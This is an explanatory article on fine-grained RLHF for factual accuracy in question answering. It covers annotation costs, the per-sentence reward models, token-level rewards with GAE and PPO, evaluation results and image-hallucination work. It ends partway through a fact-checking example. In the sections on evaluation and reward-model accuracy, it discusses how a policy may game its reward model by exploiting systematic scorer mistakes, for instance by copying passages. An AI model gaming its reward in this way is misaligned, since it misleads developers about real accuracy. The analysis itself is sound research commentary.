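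The researchers' own figures need some caution because they were testing their own hypothesis and checked about 60 answers for each tone, so the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 per cent could easily be chance. Hosking and colleagues suggest that cautious answers had a low error rate because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. None of this explains the large gap between the workers and the researchers.

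The workers were not especially inconsistent. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, agreement on factual accuracy was 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale, which Hosking and colleagues call good, though it was the lowest for any kind of fault. That experiment also showed that people have trouble judging relevance and accuracy separately, even when given a separate box for each. The researchers sometimes showed workers an answer that the model had written for a different request. Such an answer is irrelevant but no less true, and the instructions said to judge its truth regardless of the request, but workers still marked it as factually wrong more often.

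Pay may partly explain why the error labels in this project missed most of the factual errors. Workers received 30 pence for rating the overall quality of two answers and 60 pence for checking two answers for errors. Median earnings were above £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of fault, which left little time to look anything up.

QA-Feedback's workers had three advantages over this group: they had passed a test, they had more time, and they could see the evidence on the screen. To mark a conflict with the passages, they had to cite the sentence that proved it. These conditions probably produced better labels, but they also restricted the labels to what the passages could confirm or contradict.

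Thorough checking on the open web would cost much more. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 facts per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, which would mean 22 facts in a five-sentence answer. If looking up each fact took a minute, checking the answer would take 22 minutes and cost about $6 at the rate Wu and colleagues paid, excluding any search for omissions. A specialist would charge more, and a claim about medicine or law can take far longer than a minute to check.

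### Large datasets and inferred sentence labels

Some developers pay specialists, but ask them to judge whole answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset from NVIDIA with more than 40,000 pairs of answers, each judged by three to five people. Those who judged science answers needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. The guidelines encouraged annotators to check claims on the web and barred them from using language models. Each annotator recorded how much better one answer was, on a scale from −3 to 3, and justified the score in one or two sentences. A preference score doesn't show where an answer is wrong, though the justification may mention an error such as a wrong date.

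Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA report a kappa of 0.89, far above the 0.47 that CH-Wang and colleagues found for preferences. The numbers aren't comparable, because Wang and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which treats small differences on the scale as partial agreement. They also kept only the three closest scores for each pair, and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. If five people gave −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3, for example, the dataset would keep 2, 2 and 3 and drop the scores of the two people who preferred the other answer. This filtering may well produce cleaner training data, but it means the kappa no longer measures how often people disagree.

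Since so much human feedback covers whole answers, researchers have tried to work out sentence labels from it. Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *FRACTAL*, start from an assumption about how the two are related. For many tasks, an answer is sound only if every sentence in it is sound. A model estimates the probability $p_j$ that sentence $j$ is sound, and the lowest of these becomes the estimate for the whole answer:

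$$\hat{p} = \min_j p_j$$

Training compares $\hat{p}$ with the label a person gave the whole answer. Suppose an answer has three sentences, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and a person called the answer faulty. Then $\hat{p}$ is the lowest of these, 0.6, the loss is −log(1 − 0.6) = 0.92, and training lowers the second sentence's score. If the person called the answer sound, the loss is 0.51 and training raises that score. A single label doesn't identify the faulty sentence, but over many answers, claims that appear repeatedly in faulty answers and never in sound ones end up with low scores.

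Makhija and colleagues found that whole-answer labels alone gave too little guidance, so they added information about how closely a sentence resembles the source document and how likely two sentences are to deserve the same label. After training, the model labels every sentence in a sound answer as sound. In a faulty answer, it labels each sentence according to its estimates, and if these would make every sentence sound, it labels the lowest-scoring one as faulty. A final model then trains on these inferred labels. When people have only compared two answers, the method uses a version of the Bradley–Terry loss to raise the combined score of the preferred answer.

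Across six datasets and four tasks, *FRACTAL* reached up to 93 per cent of the sentence-labelling performance of a model trained on real sentence labels, with about a tenth as many human labels. There is less evidence that the labels improve a policy. The published abstract by Makhija and colleagues reports a gain of 5 percentage points from using inferred labels in RLHF for mathematical reasoning. An earlier abstract of *FRACTAL* reported a 6 per cent improvement in question answering, but the published abstract omits it.

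Inferring factual errors is difficult partly because a false sentence can closely resemble the source. The false sentence "The third most common gas is carbon dioxide" differs from a correct sentence in the passage by only two words. People's preferences also depend on many criteria besides accuracy. Makhija and colleagues illustrate their method with a question from QA-Feedback about the name of the pirate in the children's cartoon *SpongeBob*. The rejected answer describes Burger Beard, a pirate from the 2015 film. *FRACTAL* labels two of the answer's sentences 0 and describes them as inaccurate, but they are broadly right as a summary of the film. People more likely rejected the answer because it never mentions Patchy, the pirate in the television series. To infer which sentences are false, the method needs whole-answer labels based on factual accuracy.

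## From labels to reward models to the training signal

The annotators marked about 2,800 answers for training, but reinforcement learning needs scores for tens of thousands of new ones. Wu and colleagues therefore trained three reward models, one for each criterion, to predict what an annotator would mark. All three build on Longformer-base, a small language model that encodes text but can't write it, which is enough because a reward model only has to output scores. Longformer also accepts long inputs, so the input can include both the answer and the several Wikipedia passages needed to check its facts.

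### Classifying sentences and parts of sentences

The relevance model detects the C1 faults (irrelevance, repetition and incoherence). Its input is the question followed by the answer, with a separator token before each sub-sentence. A small layer on top of Longformer uses the output at each separator to label the sub-sentence that follows as "has error" or "no error". Longformer processes text in both directions, so its output at a separator can reflect the words after it. The model labels every sub-sentence in a single pass.

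Wu and colleagues dropped C1 spans of fewer than five words, because most of these carried little information or came from unusually strict annotators. For training, they labelled a sub-sentence as having an error if any remaining C1 span overlapped it. During reinforcement learning, a prediction of "no error" gives a reward of +1 and "has error" gives −1. The size of the reward doesn't reflect the classifier's confidence, so a sub-sentence with an estimated 51 per cent chance of an error gets the same penalty as one with a 99 per cent chance.

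The factuality model works the same way on whole sentences, but its input also includes the passages because the annotators judged facts only against them. Without the passages, a model could at most learn which statements tend to be wrong.

Wu and colleagues left the passages out of the relevance model's input because, intuitively, C1 errors don't depend on them. This is clearly true of repetition but less clearly true of relevance, because the annotators' instructions counted background as useful only if both the passages and the human-written answer contained it. The relevance model receives neither, so it has to predict which background a person would have wanted from only the question and the answer it is scoring.

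Annotators didn't check the facts in C1 spans, so the researchers excluded sentences with a C1 label but no C2 label from the loss. They kept these sentences in the input as context for the rest of the answer. A sentence with both labels still counted as a factual error.

Because of this exclusion, the factuality model had no training labels for sentences whose only marked fault was irrelevance. It still scores every sentence during reinforcement learning, so its score for an irrelevant sentence such as "Gravity holds the layer of air around the planet" is less reliable than its score for a direct answer to the question.

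### Learning completeness from pairs

The completeness model outputs one number for the whole answer. Wu and colleagues trained it on pairs of answers because earlier research had found that, for whole texts, comparing two is more reliable than classifying errors in one. However, no person compared these pairs. As Wu and colleagues describe in an appendix, a program built them from the corrected answers that the annotators had written:

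1. For each sub-sentence of the corrected answer, the program finds the passage sentence with the most similar wording. These passage sentences form a set, $S$, which represents what a complete answer should cover.
2. The supervised model writes four new answers to the question, and the program matches each of them to passage sentences in the same way. This gives a set $S'$ for each answer.
3. Each answer's score is the share of $S$ that it covers:

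$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{|S' \cap S|}{|S|}$$

4. The program pairs the answers, treats the one with the higher score as better, and drops ties.

Suppose the corrected answer about the atmosphere draws on four passage sentences. An answer that covers three of them scores 0.75 and beats one that covers two, which scores 0.5. Two answers that each cover two sentences tie, even if only one of them mentions argon.

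The procedure produced 6,821 pairs, and the completeness model was trained on them with the pairwise logistic loss used in ordinary RLHF. The model outputs a score, which can be negative, rather than the share itself.

The researchers checked 50 of the program's matches by hand and found that more than 90 per cent were correct. They attribute this to how often the supervised model copies from the passages, so matching by wording would probably work less well for a model that paraphrases. The score also doesn't penalize unnecessary material. An answer that copied every passage in full would score 1, and only the relevance model would lower its reward.

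For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained a fourth reward model on 14,981 pairs that people had compared for overall quality. It supplies the single score in their version of ordinary RLHF.

### One reward for each token

In fine-grained RLHF, the token at position $t$ receives this reward:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

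- $K$ is the number of criteria (three here), and $L_k$ is the number of segments in the answer for criterion $k$.
- $R_k(x, y, j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The weight $w_k$ sets how much that criterion counts.
- $T_j^k$ is the position of the segment's last token. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ equals 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else, so each score enters the reward once.
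- The final term is the usual drift penalty, with strength $\beta$, for the token $a_t$ given the prompt and the text before it, $s_t$.

The double sum is zero at most positions, so only the drift penalty remains. The model receives a relevance reward at a comma that ends a sub-sentence, a relevance reward and a factuality reward at the end of a sentence, and also the completeness reward at the end of the answer.

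Wu and colleagues fixed the factuality weight at 0.5 and tried values from 0 to 0.5 for the other two. They settled on 0.3 for both, because all three rewards then rose during training. Other weights produce answers of a different length and content. With the chosen weights, a sentence consisting of a single sub-sentence can earn four different rewards:

| | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | +0.8 | +0.2 |
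| **False** | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The carbon dioxide sentence, which is false but relevant, gets −0.2. The true but irrelevant remark about gravity gets +0.2, so these weights penalize falsehood more than irrelevance.

The formula adds up the rewards without averaging them, so each additional true and relevant sentence earns another 0.8. A relevant sentence with two commas counts as three sub-sentences, which raises its relevance reward from 0.3 to 0.9, while its factuality reward stays at 0.5.

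### A worked example

Suppose the policy writes a shorter answer about the atmosphere:

Dry air is mostly nitrogen and oxygen. Carbon dioxide is the third most common gas, and gravity holds the air in place.

If all the reward models classify the example correctly and we ignore the drift penalty, the last token of the first sentence gets 0.3 + 0.5 = +0.8, because the sentence is relevant and true. In the second sentence, the half about carbon dioxide is relevant, so the comma gets +0.3. The half about gravity is irrelevant, so the full stop gets −0.3. The factuality model scores the sentence as a whole, and because it contains a false claim, the full stop gets another −0.5. If the completeness model returns 0.2, it adds 0.3 × 0.2 = +0.06 at the same token. The total reward at the full stop is therefore −0.3 − 0.5 + 0.06 = −0.74.

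The answer's total reward is 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.74 = +0.36. If training gave the policy only this total, at the end of the answer, and the value model predicted 0, the update would make the whole answer more likely, including the claim about carbon dioxide.

PPO doesn't use the rewards directly. It converts them into advantages by generalized advantage estimation, a method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues set out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) and tested by training simulated robots to run. The method begins by working out, for each token, how much better or worse things went than the value model $V$ had predicted:

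$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The advantage adds up these differences for the token and everything after it, with a smaller weight for more distant ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The discount $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards, but in RLHF it is usually 1, which means no discount. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much a later surprise affects earlier tokens. At $\lambda = 0$, a token's advantage depends only on its own $\delta$, which keeps noise low but relies entirely on the value model. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the sum of all the rewards from that token onwards, minus what the value model expected. Schulman and colleagues show that this is correct on average even if the value model is poor, but it is noisy because each token gets credit or blame for everything that happens to follow it.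 Values in between are a compromise, and they distort the result only when the value model is inaccurate.

For the example, we assume that the value model predicts 0 everywhere, there is no discount, $\lambda$ is 0.95, and each segment is one step. The advantage of the final segment is its own reward, −0.74. The carbon dioxide segment gets 0.3 + 0.95 × (−0.74) = −0.40, and the opening sentence gets 0.8 + 0.95 × (−0.40) = +0.42. The table compares these advantages with those from a single final reward of 0.36. Its last column assumes segments of 10 tokens each and applies $\lambda$ at every token, as real training does.

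| Segment | Reward | Advantage from a single final reward | Advantage from segment rewards | Advantage at the segment's last token, with λ applied per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen and oxygen | +0.80 | +0.32 | +0.42 | +0.71 |
| Carbon dioxide | +0.30 | +0.34 | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| Gravity | −0.74 | +0.36 | −0.74 | −0.74 |

Segment rewards separate the good sentence from the bad one because a token's advantage includes only rewards that arrive at that token or later. The advantages for the tokens about carbon dioxide exclude the earlier +0.8 but include the penalty that follows. A single final reward comes after every token, so every token's advantage includes it.

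### How far a reward reaches

Because $\lambda$ applies at every token, a penalty has less influence the farther it is from the error. A reward's influence halves about every 14 tokens when $\lambda$ is 0.95, and about every 69 tokens when it is 0.99.

This makes the false claim in the example harder to correct than it appears from the calculation by segments. The factuality penalty comes at the end of the sentence, 10 tokens after the claim about carbon dioxide, so its effect on the claim is reduced by more than a third. The relevance reward at the comma is much closer, so the false claim ends up with only a slightly negative advantage, while most of the penalty falls on the true remark about gravity. If that remark were at least 18 tokens long, every token of the false claim would have a positive advantage, and the update would make the claim more likely.

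A good value model would prevent this by predicting a lower reward as soon as "carbon dioxide" appears, no matter how long the sentence continues. Segment rewards thus reduce how much training depends on the value model, but they don't remove that dependence.

Wu and colleagues tried three values of $\lambda$ and found that 0.95 worked best for fine-grained rewards and 0.99 for the single preference score. The difference makes sense because the preference score arrives at the end of an answer, which could be up to 200 tokens long. Over that length, a reward reaches the first token with about 0.004 per cent of its strength at 0.95 and about 14 per cent at 0.99. Most fine-grained rewards arrive closer to the text they score. The completeness reward also arrives at the end, however, so at 0.95 it can influence the early sentences of a long answer mostly through the value model.

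The problem is worse for longer outputs. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems through long chains of reasoning, with one reward at the end. With the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95, PPO made the model worse from the start. The value model learned from rewards that had faded to almost nothing by the time they reached the early tokens, and it began with a bias that favoured short outputs. Yuan and colleagues pretrained the value model, then trained it with a $\lambda$ of 1 while keeping 0.95 for the policy. The model needed both changes to raise its score on a set of competition problems from 5.6 to 49.0. The formula that Wu and colleagues give for training their value model doesn't include $\lambda$, so their value model should avoid the fading even where the policy's advantages do not.

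### The training loop

The policy starts as the supervised T5-large model. The value model is a smaller T5, because a larger one wouldn't fit in the available GPU memory. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The policy writes four answers to each question in a batch.
2. The reward models score the finished answers, and the combined formula gives each token its reward.
3. The value model's predictions turn these rewards into advantages.
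4. Training updates the policy and the value model several times on the same batch. The value model learns to predict, roughly, the sum of the rewards still to come.

The policy update maximises PPO's clipped objective, averaged over all tokens:

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 10 per cent. The objective stops improving once the probability rises to 12 per cent if the token's advantage is positive, or falls to 8 per cent if it is negative.

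Wu and colleagues ran this loop for about 80,000 sampled answers, or roughly five passes through the training questions. The reward models stayed fixed. They were trained on answers from the starting model, so their scores may become less reliable as the policy's writing changes. The drift penalty limits that change. Its strength $\beta$ was 0.3 for fine-grained training and 0.2 for the preference version, but the two kinds of reward are on different scales, so the numbers are hard to compare. At the end, the researchers used the reward models again to select the version of the policy with the highest reward on held-out questions.

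### How accurate the reward models are

The worked example assumed that the reward models make no mistakes, but in practice they make many. The table gives the accuracy that Wu and colleagues report for each reward model and for the model trained on overall preferences. The baseline is the accuracy from always choosing the more common label in the training data, or from guessing between two answers.

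| Reward model | Unit | Accuracy | F1 | Baseline | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Sub-sentence | 69.6% | 68.5% | 52% | 83% |
| Factuality | Sentence | 77.8% | 67.5% | 68% | 92% |
| Completeness | Pair of answers | 70.9% | n/a | 50% | n/a |
| Overall preference | Pair of answers | 57.2% | n/a | 50% | n/a |

F1 combines the share of a model's "has error" labels that are correct with the share of real errors that the model finds. It does not count error-free sentences that the model labels correctly.

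The factuality model has the highest accuracy, but it improves on its baseline by only about 10 points, compared with about 17 for the relevance model. Most sentences contain no factual error, so a model that never reported one would do fairly well. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found a similar pattern when they trained reward models on the same dataset and saved versions at many stages, starting after two training steps. Their least accurate factuality model was right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for their least accurate relevance model.

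The results for pairs are hard to compare with the results for single sentences, and the two pairwise results differ in more than their criterion. The 2,835 questions could have produced 17,010 pairs, at six per question. The completeness data contain 6,821, which suggests that the program dropped about 60 per cent as ties. The preference data contain 14,981, so the annotators apparently called only about 12 per cent ties and probably left in many close calls, which are hard to predict. The completeness labels also came from a fixed rule about wording, which a model may learn more easily than the varying judgements of 15 people. These differences make the gap between 70.9 and 57.2 per cent weaker evidence that completeness is a clearer question than overall quality. The amount of data can't explain the gap, because the preference model had more than twice as many pairs.

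All four figures may also be slightly too high. The researchers chose each model's training settings by its accuracy on the development set, and they report the relevance model's accuracy on that same set.

Judging by its accuracy and F1, the factuality model correctly flags about 23 of every 100 sentences, correctly passes about 55 and gets 22 wrong. If 32 of the 100 contain an error, as in the training data, it misses about 9 of those and wrongly flags about 13 error-free sentences. More than a third of its penalties would therefore fall on sentences in which annotators found nothing wrong. These estimates leave out sentences with only a C1 label, because they have no factual label to compare with.

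Random mistakes tend to cancel out over 80,000 answers, so they would slow training without pushing the policy in a particular direction. Systematic mistakes are more harmful because the policy can learn to exploit them. Wu and colleagues examined 20 sentences that the factuality model had misjudged and found that many were highly abstractive, meaning that they reworded the passages' information instead of copying it. They don't report whether the model usually approved false paraphrases or rejected true ones. If it rejected true ones, training would push the policy toward copying from the passages.

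The factuality model did better on the errors that matter most, which are those in direct answers to the question. These made up more than 80 per cent of the factual errors that people marked, and the model detected more than 80 per cent of them. In these errors, the policy had invented something or picked a random name from a passage. For example, it might give carbon dioxide as the third most common gas when the answer in the passage is argon.

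The relevance model makes a different kind of mistake. In all 20 misjudged sub-sentences that the researchers examined, it had either flagged background information that the annotators accepted or accepted background that they had marked as irrelevant. It rarely flagged a direct answer. Such mistakes are to be expected from a model that receives neither the passages nor the human-written answer, and people would probably disagree about some of these cases too.

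Chen and colleagues used their saved reward models to train T5 models of three sizes, and report that reward models of moderate accuracy produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They suggest that training against the most accurate reward models leads to overfitting. For factuality, the reward model that produced the best policy also gave higher and less variable rewards than the most accurate one.

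That result is not strong evidence for choosing a less accurate reward model. Chen and colleagues scored the policies with three other reward models, not with human judges, and the reported accuracies of those three are identical to those of the models by Wu and colleagues. A policy could therefore score well by exploiting mistakes that these models share with the one used to train it. The researchers also selected the best results from many combinations of reward model and training time, and some of those could have ranked highest by chance. A more modest conclusion is that accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't fully predict how useful a reward model will be, because the policy soon starts to write different answers.

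### What the extra models cost

Training the three fine-grained reward models took little compute. The relevance model took one hour on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, and the factuality model took two because the passages make its input longer. The completeness model took two hours on two GPUs. Excluding the search for good settings, the total was seven GPU-hours, compared with four for the single preference model.

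During reinforcement learning, the three reward models added only about 1 per cent to the training time, or around nine minutes in a run of about 15 hours on two GPUs. This is probably because the policy generates its answers one token at a time and then goes through several updates, while a small reward model scores a finished answer in a single pass.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless list the additional computing as a major limitation. Three reward models take up more GPU memory than one, and the 1 per cent figure depends on the reward models being much smaller than the policy. If each were as large as the policy, the reward models alone would take up three times as much memory as the policy's weights.

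Changing the policy can also add expense, because reward models trained on one model's output might not work on very different text from another. For this reason, Wu and colleagues read ChatGPT's answers themselves when they compared it with their system, rather than scoring them with reward models trained on the output of T5-large. A team training a newer model this way would have to test the old reward models on the new model's answers, and might need to pay people to mark a new set.

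## What the human-labelled experiments found about factual accuracy

Wu and colleagues tested fine-grained rewards by training four versions of T5-large, a fairly small model from around 2020, and comparing how each answered questions from QA-Feedback.

| Version | Training |
|---|---|
| Supervised | Imitates 1,000 human-written answers |
| Preference RLHF | Starts from the supervised version, then uses the single reward model for overall preference |
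| Fine-grained RLHF | Starts from the supervised version, then uses the three reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness |
| Fully supervised | Imitates all 3,853 human-written answers in the training set, without reinforcement learning |

The reward models for both kinds of RLHF learned from feedback on about 2,800 questions. The fully supervised version's data took the most human time to produce. At 15 minutes an answer, its training set would have taken about 960 hours to write, compared with about 250 hours of writing and 285 hours of marking errors for the fine-grained version.

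The researchers averaged their automatic scores over three training runs. For the human evaluation, they randomly chose 200 of the 948 test questions and sampled the answers from the three runs.

### Factual errors

The workers who had supplied the training labels also marked the test answers, following the same instructions. The researchers calculated the share of sub-sentences with a factual error. They left out sub-sentences whose only fault was irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, because the workers hadn't checked the facts in those.

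By this measure, fine-grained RLHF was the most accurate of the four. Preference RLHF also made far fewer factual errors than the supervised version it started from, even though its reward model predicted preferences poorly. However, preference RLHF produced more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than the supervised version, while fine-grained RLHF produced less than either.

The automatic scores cover all 948 test questions. The table gives the share of sentences the factuality model passed as error-free, the share of sub-sentences the relevance model passed, the average completeness score, and ROUGE, which measures how much of an answer's wording overlaps with the human-written answer.

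| Version | Factuality | Relevance | Completeness | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.749 | 0.513 | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| Preference RLHF | 0.781 | 0.482 | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Fine-grained RLHF | 0.816 | 0.513 | 0.139 | 49.93 |
| Fully supervised | 0.756 | 0.508 | 0.044 | 49.63 |

The factuality model flagged 25.1 per cent of the supervised version's sentences, 21.9 per cent after preference RLHF and 18.4 per cent after fine-grained RLHF. Relative to the supervised version, preference RLHF cut the flagged share by 13 per cent and fine-grained RLHF by 27 per cent. On these numbers, preference RLHF achieved nearly half of the improvement with a single score per answer. Imitating almost four times as many human answers cut the share by only 0.7 points. ROUGE barely changes between versions, so it would be a poor way to detect these improvements.

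The factuality column has a weakness, because its scorer is the same reward model that the fine-grained version trained against. A policy can raise its score by getting more facts right or by learning what kind of text the model tends to score highly. Preference RLHF never used the factuality model in training, so its gain of 3.2 points can't come from directly exploiting that model's mistakes, but the further 3.5 points gained by fine-grained RLHF could.

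The factuality model wrongly flagged about 19 per cent of the test sentences in which annotators had found no factual error, assuming that errors were as common in its test data as in its training data. At that rate, it would flag about 19 per cent of the sentences from a policy that never made a factual error. The fine-grained version's rate is already slightly lower, so that version may partly have learned to write sentences that the factuality model rarely flags, such as close copies of the passages. This calculation is only approximate, because the automatic score also covers irrelevant sentences, for which the false-alarm rate is unknown.

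The human evaluation is therefore the better evidence that fine-grained RLHF improved accuracy. It has a smaller problem, which is that the same workers labelled the training data and judged the results. If they consistently overlooked some kind of error, the reward model would not have learned to detect it, and the evaluation would not have counted it either.

Answers to the development questions were about 5 per cent longer after fine-grained training than before it, so the model doesn't seem to have improved its error rate by saying less.

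### Completeness and overall quality

The workers also compared pairs of answers to the same question and said which was more complete. For the two RLHF versions, they judged overall quality as well. With 200 questions, the reported percentages convert to these counts:

| Fine-grained RLHF compared with | Judged on | Better | Tied | Worse | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
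| Supervised | Completeness | 46 | 131 | 23 | about 1% |
| Preference RLHF | Completeness | 39 | 142 | 19 | about 1% |
| Fully supervised | Completeness | 44 | 122 | 34 | about 30% |
| Preference RLHF | Overall quality | 61 | 90 | 49 | about 30% |

The last column comes from a sign test, which ignores ties and assumes that each remaining verdict is equally likely to favour either version. If the two RLHF versions were equally complete, a split at least as uneven as 39 to 19 would occur in only about 1 per cent of such experiments. The advantage in completeness, 19.5 per cent wins to 9.5 per cent losses, is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

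Fine-grained RLHF's advantage in overall quality, 30.5 per cent to 24.5 per cent, could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4 points in favour of preference RLHF to about 16 points in favour of fine-grained RLHF. Wu and colleagues emphasise that their method came out ahead even though preference RLHF was trained directly on this kind of judgement. It is safer to conclude that fine-grained RLHF did at least about as well, and that a larger evaluation would be needed to show that people prefer it.

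The researchers describe the fine-grained answers as more factual and more complete than those of the fully supervised version, but a split of 44 to 34 is also weak evidence that they are more complete.

These calculations account only for chance in which questions the researchers sampled. Reinforcement learning results also vary between runs, and three runs are too few to measure that variation well.

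Workers found clearly fewer factual errors in the fine-grained answers but didn't clearly prefer them. Most answers from the two versions may have differed little, which would fit the 45 per cent of ties. Alternatively, workers comparing whole answers may have given weight to things that the three criteria leave out, or missed a wrong name that they would have found if they were searching for errors. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

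### Location and criterion changed together

Fine-grained RLHF differs from preference RLHF in both location and criterion, so the experiment can't show which of the two changes improved accuracy.

Two further versions would have helped separate the effect of locating errors from the effect of using separate criteria. One would add up the three reward models' scores and give the policy only the total at the end of the answer, much as DeepMind did with Sparrow. This would keep the separate criteria but remove the information about location. The other would reward each sentence for its overall quality, which would keep the location but merge the criteria. The detoxification experiment did isolate the effect of location, but toxicity is much easier to detect than a factual error.

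The criterion may matter a good deal, because the overall preference model was only slightly better than guessing, and splitting its score among the sentences would not have made it more accurate. However, even an accurate factuality score for the whole answer would not identify which sentence was false.

If most of the gain comes from using separate criteria, a developer could ask people how accurate each answer is and skip marking spans. Marking spans is worth paying for if most of the gain comes from locating the errors.

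The two methods also used different kinds of human label, and the researchers tuned the drift penalty and the parameter $\lambda$ separately for each. Separate tuning is fair when the aim is to find the better system, but both differences make the cause of an improvement harder to identify.

Later experiments with human labels have answered at most parts of this question. Chen and colleagues used the same dataset, but no people judged their policies. CH-Wang and colleagues used a larger, newer model, but their judges assessed general quality, so an improvement in tone or detail would count as much as removing a false statement.

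### Accuracy with the evidence supplied

Every question in the experiment came with passages that contained the information needed to answer it. The policy could avoid most factual errors just by finding the right sentence in the passages and reproducing it correctly.

Wu and colleagues' sample answers suggest that the fine-grained model often stayed accurate by copying from the passages it was given. Its answer to the question about French support for the American revolution has four sentences. The first three repeat the opening of one passage almost word for word, and the fourth is a sentence from another passage with one phrase removed. The passages support the answer well, but the answer reveals little about what the model knows.

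A model that is given no passages must rely on what it learned in earlier training. Feedback on its errors might teach it to leave out claims it is likely to get wrong, or to say that it is unsure. It is less clear that penalties for false sentences would help it recall facts, and a habit of copying from passages would not help. The results therefore apply most directly to systems that retrieve documents and answer from them, or that summarise a text.

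These findings may also apply less to stronger models, even on the same task. The researchers gave ChatGPT the task instructions and a single example, then read a number of its answers. They found the answers mostly factual and concise, but lacking the background needed to clarify an ambiguous question. ChatGPT's ROUGE score was 40.92, about 9 points below the fine-grained version's, though a model not trained on the dataset's human-written answers would be expected to match their wording less closely. If ChatGPT's main fault in 2023 was leaving things out, a reward for factual accuracy would have had less to correct in its answers than in those of T5-large.

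The carefully selected workers also gave unusually clean labels. Wu and colleagues note that users of a deployed model don't always give clean feedback. They leave open how a model could learn from noisier feedback, and how the size of the reward and value models affects the result.

### Descriptions of images

Image descriptions are simpler for people to label. If a model says that there is a red bicycle beside the door, an annotator can check the claim by looking at the picture, without searching through passages or the web. Researchers in this field usually call false details in a description hallucinations.

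Two months after the release of QA-Feedback, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, introduced M-HalDetect, a dataset of 16,000 fine-grained annotations for detailed image descriptions. They used it to train InstructBLIP, a model that responds in text to an image and a written request, directly with a fine-grained variant of DPO. They also used it to turn InstructBLIP into reward models that score descriptions for accuracy.

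The experiments tested these reward models by best-of-n sampling. A model writes several descriptions of the same image, the reward model scores each one, and the system keeps the description with the highest score. Suppose a model writes a description without false details one time in five. If it makes eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one has no false details is $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 83 per cent. The reward model then only has to give such a description the highest score.

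The reward model also worked on descriptions by other models. It reduced hallucinations by 15 per cent in LLaVA and by 57 per cent in mPLUG-OWL, and its scores correlated strongly with human judgements of accuracy. This is encouraging because reusing a reward model across models could reduce the cost of human labels. Wu and colleagues had worried that reward models trained on T5-large's answers might not work on ChatGPT's. The large difference between the two reductions shows that the benefit still depends on the model that writes the descriptions. For example, choosing among a model's attempts can't help much if they all contain the same mistake.

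Best-of-n sampling chooses between whole descriptions and doesn't change the model that writes them. The results for LLaVA and mPLUG-OWL therefore show that detailed human labels can produce a useful reward model, as the step labels of Lightman and colleagues did in mathematics, but not that a policy learns more when it is rewarded segment by segment.

Later datasets have more detailed labels. *HalLoc* (2025) criticises M-HalDetect for labelling long segments that mix true and false words and for not recording the type of hallucination. *HalLoc* contains 155,000 samples with labels for individual tokens, which distinguish errors about objects, their attributes, the relationships between them and the type of scene. In the bicycle example, such labels could mark only the word "red" if the bicycle were really blue.

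Researchers also began to replace human annotators with AI models. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) had proprietary models label a small set of descriptions sentence by sentence, and used those labels to train a cheaper detector. They then trained with a form of DPO that gives more severe hallucinations higher priority. The factuality reward for T5-large, by contrast, penalised a sentence with a slightly wrong date as much as one that named the wrong person.

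These experiments did not settle what kind of feedback people should give. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include QA-Feedback co-lead author Yushi Hu, studied the reverse task of generating images from written descriptions. It reported that nobody had yet conclusively established which form of feedback is best for learning an accurate reward function in that field.

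## Automatic fact-checkers in place of human annotators

During reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues used reward models instead of annotators, but the models made many mistakes. Paying people $1.65 to mark each of the policy's roughly 80,000 answers would have cost about $132,000, and training would have had to wait for their marks. A verifier, a program that checks text against evidence, can judge each answer soon after the policy writes it.

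### From a biography to a score

Many verifiers follow the procedure that Min and colleagues used for FActScore, their measure of factual precision. Suppose a model writes this invented biography:

Marie Curie was a physicist born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1903 and in medicine in 1911.

The second prize was in fact for chemistry. A verifier would process the biography in five steps:

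1. A language model splits the text into claims, each with one piece of information.
2. The model rewrites any claim that depends on its context. "She won it again" can't be checked until it names Curie and the prize.
3. A search program retrieves passages about each claim, for example from Wikipedia.
4. A language model reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim.
5. The program divides the number of supported claims by the total.

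| Self-contained claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was a physicist. | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | Supported |
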